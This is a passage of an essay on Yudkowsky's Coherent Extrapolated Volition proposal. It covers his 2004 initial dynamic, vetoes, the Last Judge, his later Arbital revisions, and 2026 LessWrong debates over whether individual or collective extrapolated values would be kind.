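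Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the killing at medium distance. Fred believes his own story about Steve, so he would not readily agree today, but the conclusion follows from convictions and hopes he already has. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would call the distance short, because Fred's regret after losing his hatred would seem as ordinary as his regret after opening the wrong box.

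Yudkowsky did not want people to overrule one another by claiming to know what the other person would really want. We are bad at predicting what our friends would want and too fond of interfering for their own good, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. This answers Hibbard's suspicion of people who claim to act in humanity's interests while despising its votes, but only for human rulers. The AI may overrule Fred's protest, so the proposal depends on the AI predicting what Fred would want much better than people can.

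Extrapolating the wish to be better can take the AI a long way from the present person. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves have an 80 per cent probability of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He therefore wanted these "alien, powerful, and humane" selves to have a strong power to object and much less power to direct. An instruction to bring about one narrow outcome rules out nearly all other futures, far more than an objection to one outcome does, so he asked for more agreement and more predictability before the AI obeys an instruction. A veto can still do harm. If our distant selves objected to a medicine for reasons we could not follow, people would die while the AI deferred to the objection.

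When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and either call a programmer or shut itself down.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called this procedure an "initial dynamic", a first method for working out what people want. It only has to work well enough to find out what method they would prefer. They might prefer a better form of extrapolation, a legislature or a constitution. If they don't want their extrapolated wishes acted on at all, the AI replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down.

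This was also his reason for extrapolating humanity together instead of giving each person an AI that follows their own volition. A collective extrapolation could still lead to handing everything over to individuals, but separate individual extrapolations could never change the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. In his example, a six-month-old has no plan in its mind to become a human adult, so an AI that followed only that infant's volition might turn it into some kind of super-infant. Future people might decide that this is fine, but he did not want the first programmers to decide it for them.

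Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky concluded that he had confused the initial dynamic with a description of a "Nice Place to Live". He left the text in place and added a note that it was "already obsolete". If the first procedure requires compromise, people will have to compromise even to remove that requirement, and the programmers' first attempt will be hard to escape. He now thought a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. The rules about agreement and influence, including the strong veto, might appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not slow such a rewrite. The change makes it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but it also weakens a protection against a majority that wants something terrible. He warned that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

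He also conceded that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and that he could accept this as long as the result was a nice place to live. Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, similarly suggested that superhuman minds may tend to fall into one of a few patterns of thought, and that a given person could end up in any of several, depending on circumstances. He was uncomfortable letting the most common pattern decide the future. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought a prediction over so many possible futures would probably not converge on one answer. Yudkowsky had allowed for that outcome by proposing that the AI report failure, rather than force an answer, if humanity turned out not to want anything coherent.

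### Why kindness is not written in

Yudkowsky hoped that the procedure would find "the light in the heart of humanity". He listed love, laughter, fairness, compassion and moral argument, along with naughtiness, "juvenile mischief" and the wish to be better people. This list is a longer, less solemn version of the one in his 2003 definition. He then wrote that extrapolation seeks out this light, but added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

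Yudkowsky rejected the precaution of having the AI extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. Judging compassion good and hatred bad is itself something a human mind does, and he wanted the AI to extrapolate that ability instead of copying a judgement the programmers had already made. He gave a similar answer to people who feared that everyone else was a "rotten bastard". Anyone who imagines a horrible outcome and says "Yuck" is using a standard that exists somewhere in a human brain, and extrapolation works from the part of the person that makes that judgement.

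He also doubted that anyone could write the list correctly. He pictured human values as a sum of hundreds of components, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ + ..., though he admitted that people don't really have such tidy functions. A designer with ten moral principles might, at best, give the AI rough copies of the first ten. The AI would then ignore *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅, and might keep us safe by taking away our liberty. When a reader, Christian Rovner, worried that a majority could override inalienable rights, Yudkowsky told him that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong. Yudkowsky guessed that the procedure's successor would have a bill of rights, but he would not write one himself.

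Yudkowsky tested this restraint by imagining a team of al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build a Friendly AI and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. They wonder what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew working on the same project. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. They need advice that could rescue him from errors he doesn't know he is making, and they would have to follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thought he and the programmers would each advise the other to extrapolate, and to include everyone in the world.

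Yudkowsky also refused to let the builders choose the answer when he replied to Samantha Atkins, another reader, who had suggested that a few unusually wise people might have a better goal than humanity as a whole. He asked how the AI was to recognize them. You cannot find out what "flongy" means by asking what you would mean by it if you were flongier. "Wise" has the same problem if your wiser self has to define it, because the AI needs the definition to identify that self. The AI can, however, ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then make you wiser in that sense and ask again. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". If the programmers chose the wise by their own criteria, they would be "taking over the world by proxy".

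This is a good reply to Goertzel's objection that anyone who asks what wiser humans would wish must already have a standard of wisdom. Each step uses a standard that the person already has. But people who start with different standards may end up with different values, and nothing in the method guarantees that those values will include compassion. The argument about "Yuck" has a similar limit. It shows that your horror at cruelty is part of your own extrapolated volition, but yours is only one among billions, and the others may outweigh it.

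### Whether kindness comes out

Yudkowsky's main reason for optimism was a revised version of his 2001 comparison with laser light. He argued that mutual hatreds cancel, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians or between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. He compared love to particles that can share a single state, such as photons, and hatred to particles that cannot. He also expected many disagreements to disappear once people knew more and thought better.

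The hatreds of two equal groups may well cancel out, but a small group cannot cancel the hatred of a much larger one. CEV guards against this better than the 2001 theory, which had no rule for subtracting opposition. In CEV, disagreement reduces coherence, and opposing a wish should be easier than establishing one. Suppose again that a hundred people have a fortune to divide and sixty of them want to harm a hated group. If each of the sixty hates with a strength of 3 and opposition counts double, the other forty can stop them by resisting with a strength of 3 (240 against 180), but not with a strength of 1 (80 against 180). A later version of CEV, in which representatives of each person bargain, has a different weakness. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that a tiny group that wants others to suffer could extract terrible concessions.

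In Yudkowsky's own worst case, the harm comes from selfish indifference rather than hatred. He asks what would happen if only 20 per cent of people were nice, cared about niceness or would come to care about it after extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 per cent from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might vote to let anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would not hurt the majority, and only the 20 per cent would object. The majority might also vote to rewrite the procedure so that it counted only them, or so that the minority grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

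The comparison with light does not help here, because the majority's indifference has no opposite to cancel it. The victims cannot oppose the rule either, because they do not exist yet. The minority's best hope is that it feels strongly. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so a determined fifth might block a rule that the rest want only slightly. But that protection comes from the rules about coherence and influence, which he moved out of the core of the theory two days later, and it would fail anyway if the majority badly wanted unlimited power over their own machines.

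Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but labelled his evidence for this "worthless reasoning". He still refused to adjust the procedure to rule out the bad case, because an adjustment might introduce errors or exclude something wiser than the programmers could understand. He also thought the programmers would be ashamed if it turned out that humanity would have been kind without the adjustment.

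### The Last Judge and the second attempt

The programmers could still refuse to switch the AI on. Yudkowsky wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". He suggested they might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure this would be necessary, and left the question to a future theory of how to verify a Friendly AI.

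The judge's job would be very hard. Yudkowsky was certain that something about a good future would horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge from 1800 might have vetoed a real moral improvement. A modern judge might see weeping parents alongside sophisticated arguments for what had been done to their infants, and would have to decide whether it was an atrocity or only shocking to someone from our time.

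Goertzel thought the matter too subtle for a yes or no. He proposed that living people study the results of the first extrapolation. A second machine would then extrapolate those people, and the process would repeat until successive results roughly agreed. Yudkowsky had guessed that even seeing the AI's reasoning would harm people, because they would stop inventing their own philosophies and ask their volitions instead. But he did not want them to defer to the result. He wrote that CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions if he disagreed with it. A judge therefore has grounds to say no, and an outcome is not humane simply because the procedure produced it.

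If the judge says no, the programmers may try again. Yudkowsky suggested extrapolating from an idealized typical human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of genetically varied people "in the 99% niceness bracket". He allowed about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3) of influence over the future. He thought that anyone who needed more was incompetent, and that sixteen was far too many solutions to flip through in search of a good one.

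Counting bits limits how finely the programmers can select an outcome, but even a single bit can decide whether the future permits torture. Assembling a population from the 99 per cent niceness bracket also requires someone to decide first what niceness is. If choosing leaders by the programmers' idea of kindness is taking over the world by proxy, it is hard to see why choosing an entire population that way is different.

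Yudkowsky could reply that the programmers would do this only after the plain procedure had failed, and that even then they would choose only who is extrapolated, not what those people conclude. He also claimed a right not to take part. He would decline to help people get some things even if their volitions coherently wanted them, and he thought it proper for a CEV to decline too. These conditions limit the programmers' power, but they do not remove the substantive standard. Yudkowsky wrote that the question was whether CEV would satisfactorily seek out the "light in us", so he was judging the procedure by whether it found qualities he already valued. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, replaces the niceness bracket with a narrower test, which excludes only those parts of people that would use unchecked power without caring about anyone else.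 Its designers still have to put in concern for others.

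## 2006 to 2026: restatements, objections and later uses

Yudkowsky kept drawing the distinction after 2004, though his main later statements of the theory don't use the word "humane". In an article adapted from a lecture of December 2005, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that an AI's designer has more power than a parent, because genes limit what sort of child a parent can have. He argued that whoever makes a new intelligent species is adding to the human family, so the result is "a child of humankind" and not just of its programmers. He thought it unethical to make something exactly like a human if there were other options, because "darkness is carved into our genes". He had used this idea in 2003 to defend changing human beings, and here he applied it to making a new kind of person.

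### What "right" refers to

In July 2008 Yudkowsky published *The Meaning of Right*, the culmination of a series of blog posts on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what could make moral claims true. He begins with how the brain applies the label "right". If it is right to save a child tied to a railway track, it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. Value passes backwards from the outcome to the act, but something must have value to begin with. Yudkowsky thought that for humans this original value comes from an enormous computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been served, and much else. Nobody can write it out, because it is too large and the people who use it don't know everything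 in it.

The computation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present values only approximate the morality we would reach after hearing them all. This combines the two readings of "humane", because the list of good things specifies what "right" means, and hearing more arguments corrects and completes the list.

Yudkowsky denied that this makes morality a matter of opinion. He imagines people who know no arithmetic but see every group of objects as having a "remainder-ness", which is the remainder after division by five. Seventeen objects look to them like two. The remainder is not a physical property of the objects, yet anyone who said it was three would be wrong. In the same way, a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" names a particular computation whose result does not depend on what his brain currently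 wants.

This improves on the 2003 formula. Taken literally, "what we, as humans, wish we were" would make killing humane if a pill made everybody wish they were killers. The 2008 theory avoids this by fixing the meaning of "right" before anyone takes the pill. But that meaning can still differ between people. A militiaman who wishes he were harder also uses "right" to refer to his own computation. If it still differed from Yudkowsky's after both had heard every argument, they would mean different things by the word, and each could be correct in his own sense.

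Yudkowsky accepted that no moral argument would move an AI that wanted only paperclips, and that perhaps none would move a psychopath who insists on having a whole pie that three people found together. He wrote that the fair division in that case is still a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks. He saw "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among other humans, because they share a psychology and a taste for symmetry in argument. He thought two people who disagree might be much closer if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but he acknowledged that they might not be.

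Anyone who criticizes human nature uses a human standard to do it, as with the "Yuck" of 2004. But an intuition does not settle a moral question just because somebody has it. When someone says that interracial marriage disgusts him, Yudkowsky replies with an ordinary moral argument, that it hurts nobody if both partners consent.

Later that year, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he complained that readers still thought he wanted programmers to put their own philosophies into an AI. He wanted the programmers instead to have the AI superpose "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A person reaches reflective equilibrium when, after enough thought, their principles and particular judgements no longer conflict. Yudkowsky himself pictured a good superintelligence as one that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and finally vanishes, but he thought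 he was not allowed to program that in.

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky, objected that an AI that loves whatever a certain process chooses still has a love that its maker picked, and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares does show that he values fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie. This is a good defence of the procedure, but with it Yudkowsky gives up any claim that the procedure is neutral, since he chose it because he already valued fairness, one of the qualities he had called good in 2003.

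### The later account of CEV

The definition of CEV on Arbital does not include the clause about the people we wished we were. There Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control or a better ability to modify themselves.

Self-knowledge can partly replace the old clause. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing that he does so out of goodness. He changes his mind after a printout of his emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. But, as with Fred's hatred of Steve, this works only if he would rather not act from bitterness. Yudkowsky acknowledges that self-control raises the further problem of which parts of the self should control the others. Under the 2004 definition, that authority belonged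 to the part that wishes to be better, whatever that part takes "better" to mean.

He also no longer proposed CEV for the first powerful AI, which he thought should be a "Task AGI", a system built to carry out some limited job. People could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. One reason for waiting was that even phrases such as "know more" seem to depend on values, so builders might first need an AI that can learn what they mean by their instructions.

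The prospect of agreement matters more in this version. Yudkowsky imagines two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be satisfied with a figure in between, but both could accept an AI that works out the answer from evidence. Rivals could likewise agree to extrapolate everyone's volition before they know the result. But an electron has one mass, while Yudkowsky himself thinks it unlikely that every human is implicitly asking the same moral question, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. People might still accept the procedure as fair, but they would have less reason to expect it to prove them right.

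The selfish majority of 2004 returns on Arbital in a harsher form. Yudkowsky supposes that 90 per cent of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would let themselves own and hurt artificial people, and would want this enough to outweigh the minority's objections. He proposes a check in stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by what they contributed, and their joint volition accepts or rejects the first result without amending it.
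3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in people would use unchecked power with no concern for others.
4. The contributors' volition votes again, and after a second rejection the AI shuts down.

The check gives the builders' improved selves a veto over humanity's improved selves, which is hard to reconcile with programmer independence. Yudkowsky's defence is that fairness to the 90 per cent cannot require anyone to ignore the people whom the 90 per cent would hurt. He states the principle as "Our own power may not be used against us." He also describes a human check much like the Last Judge of 2004, but suggests putting the judge in a room rigged to explode if the judge says no, so that no other information gets out.

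In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to the version of CEV in which representatives bargain. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For anybody else, failure then means a 1 per cent chance of −100 and, at best, a 99 per cent chance of +1:

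0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He concluded that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans", even with a long time to deliberate. He had lost confidence that people as they are could build it, but still presented it as the ideal use of a superintelligence that one could align perfectly.

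### Which improved self has authority

Any theory that defers to an improved version of a person has to say which improvements count. The philosopher David Sobel raised a difficulty for theories in which a perfected version of yourself, acting as an ideal adviser, determines what is good for you. In a reader's summary on Arbital, the adviser might find your life so inferior to its own that it recommends death, because it knows you would want to die if you saw the comparison. The reader suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that you could acquire with enough time and resources. To such an adviser, you would look misinformed rather than hopeless, and it would know how to improve your situation.

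The suggestion narrows the gap between the two selves, but the adviser's attitude also matters. An adviser who cared for you as a good parent cares for a small child would not recommend death, however wide the gap. Knowledge alone does not make an adviser care in this way, so the adviser's authority seems to depend partly on kindness.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in May 2026, raises a different problem, which is that the result may depend on the order of the improvements. Its example is Hitler, whom Yudkowsky had called "a human monster" in 2003. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might realize that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and give up his hatred in embarrassment. If he first gained the power to modify himself, he might notice that learning could change his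 values and make his hatred permanent before he learned anything. Giving him knowledge first might not solve this, because a man who knows everything but reasons badly can still explain the facts away, and improving his reasoning would already mean modifying him.

Some readers replied that the second Hitler has not really been extrapolated, because he refused to learn something relevant. Others thought he would have no reason to protect a hatred that was only a means to his other goals. These replies work if the hatred rests entirely on false beliefs. But it may also rest on his enjoyment of feeling superior, which could continue after he gave up those beliefs.

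A better reply is that CEV should consider every order and act only on what they have in common. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that "coherent" was never meant to imply that a person's extrapolated volition is coherent. The AI should act on the parts that are coherent, and where a person could settle into several states, it should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing one. If one route leads to liking beer and another to disliking it, the AI need not decide between them. The Hitler case is harder, because he may end up wanting to persecute people by some routes and not by others. His own volition then doesn't settle whether the AI should prevent persecution, and the victims' protection depends on everybody else's.

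If nothing turned out to be coherent, Yudkowsky would conclude that the designers had chosen a silly way of extrapolating. His test on Arbital is whether the method matches our ordinary idea of helping. Suppose somebody prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You can still help by offering all three at once, or by letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Refusing to serve them because their preferences are inconsistent doesn't help, nor does serving pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best. The test is sensible, but it means the designers use their own idea of kindness to choose the procedure, before it has produced any results.

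Goertzel preferred to do without most of the idealization. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, imagine a man called Bob Jones who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV discounts his desire to kill because of that aspiration. Goertzel's earlier alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, drops the desire because it is presumably uncommon and does not fit a compact, consistent model of what humanity values. Goertzel and Pitt later preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, because they wanted to combine the essential elements of different views into a harmonious whole rather than average them. People must agree that the blend includes enough of what matters to them. This avoids asking which improved self has authority, but if hatred of Martians were popular and its supporters thought it essential, Bob's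 wish to be better would no longer carry special weight against it.

### Whether improved people would agree

Yudkowsky's warnings about AI make disagreement between people more worrying. If a small error in an AI's values can ruin the future, a small but lasting difference between two people's values might lead one of them to create a future that the other finds worthless. The best reply is that CEV needs people to agree on only some things. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent that outcome and leave the toppings alone. But cruelty may be among the things people disagree about.

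A 2026 debate on LessWrong took up this question for individuals, since people now often use "CEV" to mean what one idealized person would want. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that most people, including most of those we call evil, would use unlimited knowledge and security to create a world of happy, flourishing beings. He claimed that even a dictator's considered values would probably give a much better future than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He did not claim that all minds converge, and he allowed that humans might end up far apart.

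Habryka's main reason was that dictators commit many of their worst acts, such as buying off cronies, crushing rivals and faking elections, to stay in power. A ruler with nothing to fear would have no need to do these things. Dictators also have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. A vengeful ruler might torture particular enemies forever, which Habryka agreed would be bad, but to outweigh the good in a vast civilization he would have to keep creating new victims. Habryka thought very few people would want this after reflection.

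The argument about power is convincing for cruelty that serves a purpose, but some people seem to enjoy domination for its own sake. One reader replied that many people like having a group they are allowed to be cruel to. A religious zealot who at first wanted people in hell because God wills it, the reader added, might come to want hell for its own sake and keep wanting it after losing his faith. The reader also suggested that a selfish dictator might save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small population to terrorize, leaving no vast happy civilization to offset the suffering. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

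*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, guesses that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would still hurt others for non-strategic reasons after becoming godlike and secure, and that such people are more common in positions of power. A reader guessed that under 5 per cent would want suffering on a large scale, and thought that revenge against particular enemies should be counted separately. Habryka suggested that a survey might settle one underlying question, whether people would choose to keep important false beliefs.

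The argument for pessimism bears directly on Yudkowsky's definition. Good people wish to stay good and might use new powers to become better, but people who do not care about others see no reason to start. If so, the wish to be better improves only people who already care. Another reader was more hopeful, arguing that even indifferent people would want to keep having new thoughts, and that without fear or scarcity those thoughts might gradually lead them to care. That could happen, but a person's present wishes do not guarantee it.

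The same author thought a group would be safer than an individual, because some members would choose good things for everyone and the indifferent might not object as long as they were left alone. Yudkowsky hoped for something similar from extrapolating humanity together. The argument works when the rest are indifferent, but fails in Yudkowsky's case of a majority that strongly wants to own other people.

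### Who is counted

CEV extrapolates the volition of the people alive when the AI runs it. Some critics think this leaves out too many of those the AI will affect. Adrià Moret (2023) proposed a "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition" that also takes sentient non-humans into account.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three replies to the suggestion that CEV should include all mammals. First, the suggestion could be a mistake. If it is right, humanity's extrapolated volition can add the other mammals later, but including them from the start might make an error permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might have terrible preferences, such as to become gods and rule over other suffering animals. Third, some people may not care about animals, and it is fair to ask those who do to use some of their own influence to protect them. He expects this to be enough, since few people would gain much from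 hurting animals once a superintelligence had met their needs, and a small minority that strongly objected could stop them.

Yudkowsky recognizes that the first two replies would also justify extrapolating only the AI's builders, since the builders' volition could add the rest of humanity if that were right, and the rest of humanity might have terrible preferences too. He therefore relies on the third reply and the politics behind it. Living people can support the project, oppose it or get angry at being left out, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary for them to agree on. The dead cannot object, and humanity can still choose to include them. Small children and tribes that have never heard of AI cannot object either, but he includes them mainly because ignoring powerless living people would make the builders "jerks", so his boundary depends on decency as well as bargaining power.

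A reader commenting on the same page disputes that the boundary is obvious. A rich person might argue for weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist for counting everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children for counting future generations. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal votes may work badly, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

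Yudkowsky's strongest point is that a process that starts with humans can end with nonhumans mattering too. Some people have already used their human minds to reach moral views that give humans no special place. If most people would do the same after enough thought, CEV would take nonhumans into account without an explicit instruction to do so. Those left out of the process therefore depend on how compassionate the people included turn out to be. Animals have human advocates today, but the artificial people in Yudkowsky's example do not yet exist, and if 90 per cent of humanity wanted to own them, only the contributors' veto could prevent it.
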